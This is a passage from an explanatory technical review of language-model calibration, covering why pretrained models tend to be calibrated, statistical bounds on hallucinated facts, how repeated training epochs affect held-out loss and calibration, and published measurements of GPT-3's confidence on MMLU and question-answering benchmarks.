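On this account, calibration depends on the loss on text kept out of training, and the number of epochs matters only through its effect on that loss. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why all the base language models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, while image classifiers vary so much in calibration. Developers of language models watch the held-out loss closely and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training while the test loss gets worse, as in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

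Training for only a few epochs can therefore produce a calibrated model, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A model can go through its data several times and stay calibrated if its held-out loss is still falling and no simple correction would lower that loss further. Logistic regression, in the example above, remains miscalibrated even with unlimited fresh data, and a model that stops learning too early may still have many easy ways to lower its loss.

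Evidence from GPT-3 can't distinguish between the two explanations. Brown and colleagues trained it on most of its text only once and found little sign of overfitting in its validation loss, so it should be calibrated under either explanation. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs models trained repeatedly on the same data without a rise in held-out loss.

A model's held-out loss can fall, however, without the model reaching local loss optimality. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to every claim in a set, and 60% of the claims are true. It is perfectly calibrated, with a loss of 0.673 nats. Later it learns to divide the claims into two equal groups. It assigns 95% to the claims in one group, of which 90% are true, and 30% to those in the other, of which 30% are true. Its loss falls to about 0.478 because it discriminates much better, but its ECE rises from 0 to 0.025. Stopping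 training before the held-out loss rises therefore prevents the severe overconfidence of the image classifiers, but it can leave a few points of miscalibration.

### Text unlike the training data

The theory implies calibration only on the distribution that the model was trained on, and models aren't pretrained solely on the trivia questions or school mathematics used to test them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data is so large and varied that a model may behave as if it had been trained on such tests, provided that the questions and the prompt resemble something in the data. This assumption is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove it. It can fail when the prompt format is unusual, even if the questions stay the same.

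Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, so its probabilities match the truth only to the extent that the training text does. Even familiar questions can cause miscalibration when the most common answer in that text is false. Suppose 80% of web pages on a subject repeat a popular myth and 20% correct it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 80% predicts those pages well but is far too confident in a false claim. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions.

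Calibration on average can also hide errors in subgroups. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of its answers about chemistry and local history, but gets 90% of the chemistry answers and 50% of the history answers right. With equal numbers of each, it is calibrated overall. No function of the confidence alone can correct the subgroup errors, because the 70% would have to rise to 90% for chemistry and fall to 50% for history.

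Nakkiran and colleagues outline how their theory extends to multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many groups. A model should be calibrated on each of two kinds of questions if it can predict its own answers and identify which kind of question it has been given. Trivia and school mathematics are easy to tell apart, so the researchers expect calibration on both. Their outline gives much less reason to expect calibration within groups that differ in ways the model can't readily detect, such as questions whose usual source is unreliable.

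### Calibrated tokens and long passages

A language model can have calibrated next-token probabilities and still write poor text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated for the next token but mostly produce gibberish.

Modern models are far better, but when they generate text, each prediction still follows text the model wrote itself, including any odd choices, rather than text from the data as in training. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect over long passages by comparing a model's entropy, the average log loss it would incur on its own generated text, with its log loss on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. Entropy that is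 too high is associated with incoherent text, and entropy that is too low with repetitive text.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage. On the models' own text, the entropy rose steadily, so the models became more uncertain as they wrote.

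Larger models were little better calibrated than small ones on the Wikipedia passages and stories. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating calibration error to model size and found exponents of around −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. They calculate that even with an exponent of −0.10, developers would need ten billion times as much data to cut the error by a factor of ten.

Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the generated text goes wrong after any token that was seen only once in training. Human language has so many rare words and expressions that a larger dataset always brings in new ones. If the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to 1 ÷ i^α, the chance of producing a token seen only once scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For ordinary text, α is about 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data hardly helps.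 For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. They acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relation firmly.

These results are consistent with the theory of local loss optimality, which concerns predictions on text from the training distribution. But they limit what we can infer about a thousand-word essay from calibration on short answers.

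### Why a calibrated model produces false facts

Rare items also explain why a calibrated model can't avoid stating falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume each training document contains at most one fact, and define the monofact rate as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents. The denominator includes repeated mentions, so the rate is not the share of facts seen exactly once, as it is often described. If ten documents mention one fact five times, another twice and three others once each, the monofact rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

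The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the share of mentions that are of facts occurring only once to gauge how much the training data leaves out. If 30% of the mentions in a sample are of such facts, about 30% of the mentions in further text from the same source will be of facts missing from the sample.

A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for facts it has not seen. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and there are far more false ones than true ones, since a person could have had any number of lunches but had only one. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore goes to false statements. Under their simplest assumptions, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

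rate of false facts ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false facts) − 7 ÷ √n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a perfectly calibrated model with a monofact rate of 30% must produce false facts at a rate of at least about 29%.

The theorem holds even if the training data contains no errors, but it applies only to text generated without a prompt and assumes that all unseen statements are equally plausible given the training data. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two conclusions that depend on these assumptions: that false facts must occur, and that their rate roughly equals the probability of unseen facts. It explains that if unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often people would mention them, the error term grows with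 the corpus until the bound becomes uninformative.

Many false statements fall outside the theorem. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to get it wrong. Most published articles appear in many lists and citations, so the theorem doesn't explain invented references either. Kalai and Vempala suggest both kinds of error may come from other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

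The miscalibration term implies a trade-off between avoiding false statements and being calibrated. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would state no false ones, but it would give no probability to the unseen facts that make up 30% of new text. Extra epochs could push a model in this direction by making it favour the facts it has memorised. They add no new facts, so the share of unseen facts in future text stays the same. The model might therefore produce fewer falsehoods of this kind but be worse calibrated.

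Miao and Kearns tested the relation between the three quantities in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations confirm that more novelty in the training data leads to more false facts, as the theory predicts. But the effects varied so much in strength across types of model and data that Miao and Kearns treat the relation as qualitative. The bound is therefore a poor way to forecast a particular model's error rate.

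Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". They show that a model that generates text can also classify statements as valid or invalid, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the statements are hard to classify, they must also be hard to generate without error. Roughly, the generation error rate is at least twice the classification error rate, minus a term for miscalibration and a term that is small when invalid statements far outnumber valid ones.

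For arbitrary facts, this again gives a lower limit on the error rate close to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the exact formula gives about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to this limit, so the limit can't be raised much.

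A version of the easy-gain argument connects the result to log loss. If the model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements whose individual probabilities are above the threshold, multiplying those probabilities by some common factor other than one will lower the log loss. A well-trained model should therefore have no such mismatch. This is a weaker requirement than a low ECE, because it checks the total at only one threshold.

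Kalai and colleagues stress that false statements are inevitable only for base models. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never say anything false, but it would predict text poorly and, by their measure, be badly miscalibrated.

A calibrated model can therefore still state false facts. A model with no information about a person's birthday may give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. These probabilities are calibrated, but a date chosen from them will be wrong more than 99% of the time. A reader who sees only a fluent sentence containing the date can't tell that its probability was low.

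## Experiments that repeat the training data

When a model trains on the same text again, its held-out loss and its calibration can change separately. Suppose a model makes a set of predictions with 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right, for a log loss of 0.325 nats and an ECE of zero. Further training might lower both its confidence and its accuracy to 80%, which would raise the loss to 0.500 but leave the ECE at zero. Further training might instead make it overconfident, with 99% confidence and the same 90% accuracy, which would raise the loss to 0.470 and the ECE to 0.09.

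A rise in held-out loss therefore doesn't show that a model has become overconfident. Most experiments with repeated data report only the loss, and the few that measure calibration concern fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset.

### What repetition does to held-out loss

Two early studies seemed to disagree. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues repeated a small part of the training text many times. According to Chudnovsky and colleagues, the damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, and Hernandez and colleagues expressed it as a drop in the model's effective size. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues instead repeated the whole dataset and found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text.

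Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeats were worth. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, give it as

N′ = N × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(K − 1) ÷ R*))],

where N is the size of the dataset, K the number of passes, N′ the size of a fresh dataset that would do as well in one pass, and R* a constant of about 15.4. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original data and 16 passes about 10.6 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

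Yan and colleagues dispute this formula's implication that a fourth pass is worth the same for a small dataset as for a large one. They analysed linear regression because its mathematics is tractable, and proved for one standard case that K passes are worth about K times the data as long as K is much smaller than the logarithm of the dataset size, N. Beyond that point, the benefit levels off at a multiple of log N. In their language-model experiments, which used up to 200 billion repeated tokens, the levelling-off point also grew in line with log N.

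The formula also wrongly implies that an extra pass can never hurt. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher held-out loss.

Chai and Xiong ran two main sets of experiments on web text from Common Crawl. In one, they gave models of very different sizes the same billion tokens. In the other, they gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, so larger models got more text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) used much smaller datasets. Min looked for the training settings that make the most of a fixed dataset. Chudnovsky and colleagues returned to Hernandez's design, in which 10% of the training tokens come from a small pool of repeated documents and the other 90% are new.

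| Study | Model size (parameters) | Text repeated | Result on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, same data for all | 127 million to 2 billion | All of 1 billion tokens | Lowest loss after 15.3 epochs for the smallest model, 3.6 for the largest |
| Chai and Xiong, data in proportion to size | 23 million to 1.2 billion | All of 2.5 tokens per parameter | Lowest loss after 3.7 to 4.4 epochs |
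| Yang and colleagues | One size, several datasets | All of 10 to 100 million tokens | Lowest loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs |
| Min | 1.5 billion | All of 1 billion tokens | Lowest loss after 8, 20 or 32 epochs, depending on the settings |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | A pool supplying 10% of tokens | Highest loss at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model, 155 for the largest |

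### Why the best number of epochs varies

Much of the variation comes from the amount of distinct text per parameter. A large model can memorise a billion tokens more easily than a small one, so it starts to overfit sooner. Chai and Xiong's smallest models, with 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. When the amount of text grew with model size, the best number of epochs on Common Crawl barely changed.

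Chai and Xiong measured the cost of repetition against a model of the same size trained for as long on fresh text. For models that repeated their whole dataset, the cost closely followed

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ distinct tokens.

The extra loss is in bits per byte, which is log loss in base 2 divided by the length of the text in bytes. A model with a billion parameters that makes four passes over five billion tokens has a z of 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.012 bits per byte, which fits Muennighoff's finding that four passes add little loss. If the same model makes four passes over only one billion tokens, z is 3 and the extra loss rises to about 0.066.

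Regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, also makes a large difference. Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at each step) nor dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), which are two common kinds. Their models with one and two billion parameters did best after about four epochs. Min's model, which was between these in size and also trained on a billion tokens, did best after eight epochs with large batches. A batch is the text the model processes between adjustments of its weights. With smaller batches, whose noisier adjustments probably discourage memorising, the model did best after 20 epochs.

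Min then cut the documents into new training sequences on every pass, used a single table of token representations for both input and output, and added weight decay to that table. The best number of epochs rose to 32, and the held-out loss fell to 2.946 nats. The smaller batches had already lowered it from 3.124 to 2.977. For a model with 153 million parameters, the same changes raised the best number of epochs from 40 to 240. The two papers used different web collections, which may explain some of the difference, but Min's own comparisons hold the text fixed. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to overfitting unless we also know the model's size, the amount of distinct text and the training settings.

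Repeating a subset of the training data, unlike repeating all of it, does the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. In the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the repeated text always took up 10% of training, so more repeats meant a smaller pool of repeated text. The most harmful pool held about 50,000 tokens for the model with 34 million parameters and about 4.5 million tokens for the model with 344 million. A likely explanation is that pools of intermediate size are large enough to take up capacity and repeated often enough for the model to memorise them. A tiny pool would take little capacity to memorise, and the model would learn almost as much from a large pool repeated only a few times as from fresh text. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it isn't specific to language models.

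At the worst setting, the held-out loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. Loss falls slowly as developers add computing power, so even these small increases matter. The largest model did only as well as one trained on fresh text with two thirds of the computation.

Chai and Xiong found that models overfit sooner on computer code, which is more predictable than prose. With 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, models trained on code did best after about three epochs and were clearly worse after 12 than after one. Models trained on Common Crawl still did better after 12 epochs than after one.

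The order of the repeats had the largest effect. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text many times in a row, instead of once per pass through the dataset, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, and the gap between the loss on seen and unseen text almost disappeared. A small gap, which OpenAI relied on in its check of GPT-3, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model predicts new text well. OpenAI spread GPT-3's repeats over the whole run, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have this problem.

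### How much of a rise in loss is overconfidence

An experimenter can separate the two causes of a higher loss. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out the relevant identity. A model's expected log loss is the sum of three parts:

- the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove;
- the information in the preceding text that the model's predictions fail to capture;
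- the calibration error, which is the loss the model could save by replacing each of its probability distributions with the actual frequencies of what follows it.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the calibration error of 45 saved versions of publicly available models by fitting a correction to each one's probabilities and measuring how much it lowered the loss on other text. The correction never lowered the loss by as much as 0.34%. This agrees with the theory that pretraining leaves few easy gains, although a correction of one particular form can miss some miscalibration.

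The experiment didn't vary the number of epochs, but recalibration had a small effect compared with the harm repetition can do. The worst repeated pools in the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues raised the loss by up to 4.2%, more than ten times as much as recalibration lowered it in ordinary models. Either the models trained on repeated data mainly lost useful information, or repetition made them much worse calibrated than usual. Recalibrating models trained for one, four and sixteen epochs would show which, but the studies of repeated pretraining above report only total loss, which combines the two effects.

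Yang and colleagues provide an indirect clue. They trained several models on the same repeated text and averaged their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The average deteriorated less in late training than a single model did. Their theory, worked out for a simplified regression model with squared error, explains this with

loss of the average = shared error + (one model's error − shared error) ÷ number of models.

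Shared error here means the error that independently trained models have in common. In the case they analyse, it stays bounded while the error specific to each model keeps growing, and averaging over four models cuts the model-specific error to a quarter. So some of the damage from repetition comes from errors specific to each model, rather than from a lasting fault that all models learn from the data. Models that are confidently wrong in different ways would show this pattern. But averaging can also make predictions more accurate, so the result doesn't establish that the individual models were overconfident.

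### Calibration after one, three and five epochs

The most direct evidence on epochs and ECE comes from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, which mainly studies whether models can propose materials that aren't in their training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had already post-trained it, so it was not a base model.

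The task was to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements, some target properties and a description of its crystal structure that left out the elements. The researchers took training materials from the November 2024 version of a database and tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version.

The researchers built training sets in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. An example counted as a monofact if its combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, occurred only once in the set. The model first made one pass over 10,000 examples that each paired a description with a formula. It then trained on 4,000 examples that also contained worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. In this second stage, the researchers compared one, three and five passes over the same examples.

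They sampled 16 answers to each test question and measured confidence in a formula as the share of answers that gave it. They computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins.

After one epoch, the ECE was about the same whatever the share of monofacts. After three or five epochs, it rose with the share of monofacts (p < 0.0001 in both cases). Repetition therefore harmed calibration most when most of the training examples were monofacts. Uzunoglu and colleagues plot the ECEs but don't list their values, so the size of the effect is hard to state precisely.

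The number of epochs affected accuracy as well as calibration. After one epoch, the model found more of the new materials as the share of monofacts rose, but after three or five epochs it no longer did. Extra epochs helped when the training set had few monofacts, while a single epoch worked best when it had many. At high shares of monofacts, extra epochs therefore worsened both accuracy and calibration, whereas the image classifiers of the 2010s had gained accuracy as they lost calibration.

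Five passes over the same 4,000 examples take five times as many training steps as one pass, and the researchers had no comparison group trained on 20,000 different examples. The higher ECE could therefore come from the additional fine-tuning rather than the repetition. This is probably not the whole explanation, because training on sets of the same size with fewer monofacts took the same number of steps but raised ECE less.

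Calibration was also hard on this test because more than 70% of the test materials combined elements in ways not found in the training set, and the mix of elements had shifted between the two versions of the database. The theory of pretraining predicts calibration only on text like the training data. Repetition may have made the model's answers more uniform without making them right more often, which would appear as overconfidence on unfamiliar questions.

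### Fine-tuning and the ranking of answers

Fine-tuning datasets are usually small enough to train on several times. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares several ways of scoring a model's confidence before fine-tuning, after one epoch and after the last epoch. The paper describes the changes as changes in calibration, but its measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is a measure of discrimination, or how well a score picks out the answers to discard. A ratio of 0 is no better than discarding at random, 1 means the answers are discarded in the best possible order, and a negative value is worse than random.

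On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the ratio for the average token probability rose from 0.064 before fine-tuning to 0.364 after one epoch. After the full course it was 0.345, and this difference from the one-epoch figure was well within the variation between runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratio stayed near zero. Another score became worse than useless on SQuAD, as its ratio fell from 0.094 to −0.039 after one epoch and −0.238 after the full course.

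Extra epochs can thus make one measure of a model's confidence unreliable while another stays reliable, even when both come from the same model on the same questions.

### Repeating some facts more than others

In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, every example in the second stage appeared equally often. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns instead repeated only a few examples, which is closer to what OpenAI did with GPT-3's favoured sources.

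The simplest experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it by counting pairs in the training data. This data consisted of facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. If a director follows a title in one of four cases, the model gives that director a probability of 25%. Counting every case twice changes the fraction to two out of eight, which is still 25%. Counting only that one case twice changes it to two out of five, or 40%.

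In the experiments, miscalibration rose when Miao and Kearns counted some of the statements twice and returned to its starting point when they counted nearly all of them twice. Repeating about 6% of the statements raised miscalibration considerably and in some cases halved the model's rate of false statements. In a model that only counts, repetition causes miscalibration only if it is uneven. A neural network differs because each further pass over the same text changes its weights.

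Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four neural language models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. They trained each model normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated a small share of the biographies five or ten times. In their main example, they trained T5-small, a Google model, and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. About 28% of the training examples were monofacts, with or without the repetition. Miscalibration rose and stayed higher, while the rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

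In a broader comparison at about the same share of monofacts, the rate of false statements fell by up to 38% and miscalibration rose by up to 17%, a trade-off that Kalai and Vempala's theorem allows.

The two T5 models made fewer false statements when the repetition came at the end of training, but not when it came at the start. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition lowered the rate of false statements by 8% to 10%, while late repetition raised it. GPT-3 has the same basic design as GPT-2, so the 40% reduction shouldn't be expected to apply to it. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference between T5 and GPT-2 comes from how the two designs process text, but they didn't test this.

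Their measure of miscalibration compares how often a model produces statements with how often those statements should occur, so it also differs from ECE. If a statement should make up 1% of a model's statements but makes up 5% because the training data repeated it, the excess counts as miscalibration even though the statement is true. A model can be miscalibrated in this sense and still be right 90% of the time when it answers questions with 90% confidence.

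OpenAI gave WebText2 far more weight in GPT-3's training mixture than its share of the collected text. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would be miscalibrated relative to the collected text as a whole, but only because its developers chose different proportions for training. That choice does not necessarily make the model overconfident when it answers questions.

### What carries over to GPT-3

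GPT-3 repeated less text than almost any model in these experiments. It saw each distinct token about 1.3 times on average. Chai and Xiong summarise their runs on a fixed dataset with the rule that loss is lowest after about

4.5 × (distinct tokens ÷ parameters)^0.51 epochs.

GPT-3 had about 1.4 distinct tokens per parameter. By this rule, repetition would have started to raise its held-out loss after roughly five epochs, and OpenAI stopped training well before then. The ratio is within the range tested, although GPT-3 is nearly 90 times larger than the largest model in the experiments.

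However, the average hides differences between the sources. The ones GPT-3 went over two to three times were tiny relative to the model, with about 0.11 tokens per parameter for WebText2 and 0.02 for Wikipedia. Two or three passes are therefore less reassuring for GPT-3 than they would be for a small model.

The closest comparison is another experiment by Chai and Xiong, in which half of the training tokens came from a pool that the model saw twice and the rest were new. For models with 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the repetition raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Scaling that result with their fitted exponents gives an increase of very roughly 0.01 bits per byte for GPT-3's repeats of WebText2, or about 0.03 nats per token if a token is four bytes long. This is a long extrapolation and could be wrong by a large factor. It also doesn't settle how much the repeats affected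 calibration. If the whole increase came from overconfidence, it would be about as large as the 0.023 nats that a forecaster loses on average by saying 70% when the right probability is 60%.

The formula fitted by Chudnovsky and colleagues can't improve on this estimate because, for a model of GPT-3's size, it puts the most harmful number of repeats below one, which is impossible. They acknowledge that the formula breaks down for very large models and treat it only as a sign that the capacity to memorise grows faster than computing power.

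The calibration experiments are even weaker evidence about GPT-3. Three passes were enough to raise the ECE of gpt-oss-20b when most of its examples were unique, and GPT-3's training included about as many passes over Wikipedia, which is full of facts that few other sources state. But gpt-oss-20b's training included nothing new after the first pass over the 4,000 examples. When OpenAI repeated a text in GPT-3's training, about four fifths of the other training tokens were new, so training could correct any overconfidence that spread beyond the repeated text. Miao and Kearns mixed repeated and unrepeated examples, but they repeated the chosen ones up to ten times in the last third of training, whereas OpenAI repeated whole sources two or three times over the full run.

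No published experiment seems to have varied the number of pretraining epochs in a model with several billion parameters and measured its calibration, though one could appear in a paper on another subject. A good test would compare models with the same held-out loss, some trained on fresh text and some on repeated text. Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model would be useful for testing whether repetition harms calibration even when held-out loss doesn't rise, because its held-out loss was still improving after more than 20 passes.

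## Measurements of GPT-3's own confidence

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers cautioned that the model was "not necessarily well-calibrated in its predictions on novel inputs". Their evidence was that GPT-3's performance on standard benchmarks varied much more than people's. But a model with uneven accuracy can still be well calibrated if its confidence varies to match.

OpenAI's researchers published no calibration curve for GPT-3, so outsiders had to measure its confidence. Their measurements date from 2020 to 2022 and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced.

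### Confidence in 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test (MMLU) has 14,079 scored questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

Each prompt named the subject, gave the question and its options, and ended with "Answer:". Few-shot prompts put up to five solved questions from the same subject before the new one, and zero-shot prompts had none. The researchers read the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its answer. To check calibration, they compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy in that subject.

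GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy was about 37.7%, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy reached 24 percentage points in some subjects. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.63 across subjects. With demonstrations, accuracy rose to 43.9%, the largest gap fell to 14 points, and the correlation rose to 0.81. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated and that demonstrations improved its calibration only somewhat.

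GPT-3 also made some errors with high confidence. When asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, few-shot GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs. Many of its other confident errors were also correct answers to slightly different questions.

The correlations are weaker evidence about calibration than the gaps are. If GPT-3's confidence had been exactly 20 points too high in every subject, the correlation would have been 1. The rise from 0.63 to 0.81 with demonstrations is closer to an improvement in discrimination than in calibration, because it means GPT-3's confidence became a better guide to which subjects it did well in.

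### How much of the gap could be chance

A subject's measured accuracy is only an estimate. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of about 40%, its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. The published figures are also the largest of 57 gaps, and the largest of many chance errors is usually much bigger than one standard error. If GPT-3 had been perfectly calibrated and every subject had only 100 questions, the largest gap would typically have been about 12 points. The subjects average 247 questions, so chance would probably have produced a smaller maximum than that.

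Chance therefore can't explain the zero-shot gap of 24 points, which is nearly five standard errors even for a subject with 100 questions. The largest few-shot gap, 14 points, is weak evidence by itself. If every subject had 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap that large in at least one subject about one time in four. The real probability is lower because many subjects have more questions.

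Hendrycks and colleagues give one figure beyond subject averages, a root-mean-square calibration error of 19.4% for zero-shot GPT-3 in elementary mathematics. This measure resembles ECE, but it is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Small samples inflate such scores, although 19.4% is well above the 10% that Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect with fewer than 500 predictions.

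Subject averages give less information than a full calibration curve, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a subject, as they can within a wide bin. A subject with a small gap between average confidence and accuracy can therefore have a large ECE. But the ECE for any group of questions is at least as large as the group's gap, so GPT-3's zero-shot ECE in its worst subject was at least about 0.24. Its ECE over the whole test could still have been much lower if it was overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others.

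*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) points out that even a system that guesses at random can have a perfect ECE. With four options, it would have to report 25% confidence every time. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 26% in college chemistry, so it would be calibrated there only if it spread its probability almost evenly over the four letters. This is harder if the prompt biases the model towards particular letters regardless of the question.

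### Free-form answers from a later model

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable verdict in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*. By default, however, they used code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model that they describe as "also known as Codex or GPT 3.5". They chose it because it was the most accurate on most of the datasets they tried. Their calibration results therefore do not describe the model that OpenAI published in 2020.

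The test questions were factual, listed no answer options, and came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions need at least two steps of reasoning. An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer. The prompts contained solved examples but no passages in which the model could find the answer.

Si and colleagues measured GPT-3's confidence in two ways. The first adjusted an answer's string probability for length by taking its Nth root, where N is the number of tokens. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a string probability of 0.36 and a confidence of 0.60. The second sampled ten answers and used the most frequent answer's share as the confidence. They compared the results with DPR-BERT, a much smaller supervised system that finds relevant passages and extracts answers from them.

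The last column of the table gives the Brier score, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy as their confidence.

| Questions | Model and reading of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | DPR-BERT | 36.1% | 0.294 | 0.335 | 0.231 |
| Natural Questions | code-davinci-002, string probability | 40.5% | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
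| Natural Questions | code-davinci-002, agreement | 40.2% | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.240 |
| TriviaQA | code-davinci-002, string probability | 73.8% | 0.038 | 0.159 | 0.193 |
| TriviaQA | code-davinci-002, agreement | 73.2% | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| HotpotQA | code-davinci-002, string probability | 29.8% | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.209 |
| HotpotQA | code-davinci-002, agreement | 28.5% | 0.207 | 0.199 | 0.204 |

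On Natural Questions, code-davinci-002 was clearly better calibrated than DPR-BERT, but DPR-BERT was a weak baseline, with a Brier score much worse than a constant forecast's. On HotpotQA, the string probability of code-davinci-002 also did worse than a constant forecast. Agreement had a lower ECE than string probability on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but a higher one on TriviaQA.

Si and colleagues report that most of the calibration error came from overconfidence. Some of this overconfidence may come from how they measured confidence, which was by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a person's name takes five tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.4 and the other four a probability of almost 1. The probability of the whole name is then about 0.4, but the measured confidence is the fifth root of that, about 0.83.

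The agreement measure has a similar problem. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. If a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 40% and six others 10% each, sampling at 0.7 raises the leading answer's share to about 55%. Taking the largest share among only ten samples raises the estimate further. Exact matching can also make a model look overconfident, because a correct answer in different words counts as wrong. These choices don't always cause a large calibration error, as the ECE of 0.038 on TriviaQA shows.

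The number of demonstrations had no steady effect on calibration. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 37.0% with two demonstrations to 42.8% with 64, while the ECE based on string probability rose from 0.117 to 0.134. Si and colleagues use this comparison to show that more examples improve accuracy but not necessarily calibration. Between those two points, the ECE was 0.134 with four examples, 0.244 with eight and 0.189 with 16. They report only one result for each number of examples, so the jump at eight could come from the particular examples in that prompt.

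The calibration of code-davinci-002 hardly depended on which dataset its examples came from. With examples from Natural Questions, it had an ECE of 0.016 on TriviaQA and 0.241 on HotpotQA, both slightly lower than with examples from the matching dataset. DPR-BERT did much worse when trained on questions from Natural Questions, with ECEs of 0.331 and 0.457 on the same two tests.

### Using confidence to choose answers

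Even badly scaled confidence can help a user decide which answers to trust. Si and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and measured the accuracy of those at the top.

| Confidence score | All answers | Most confident half | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR-BERT, Natural Questions | 36.1% | 41.9% | 60.1% |
| String probability, Natural Questions | 40.5% | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, Natural Questions | 40.2% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
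| String probability, TriviaQA | 73.8% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
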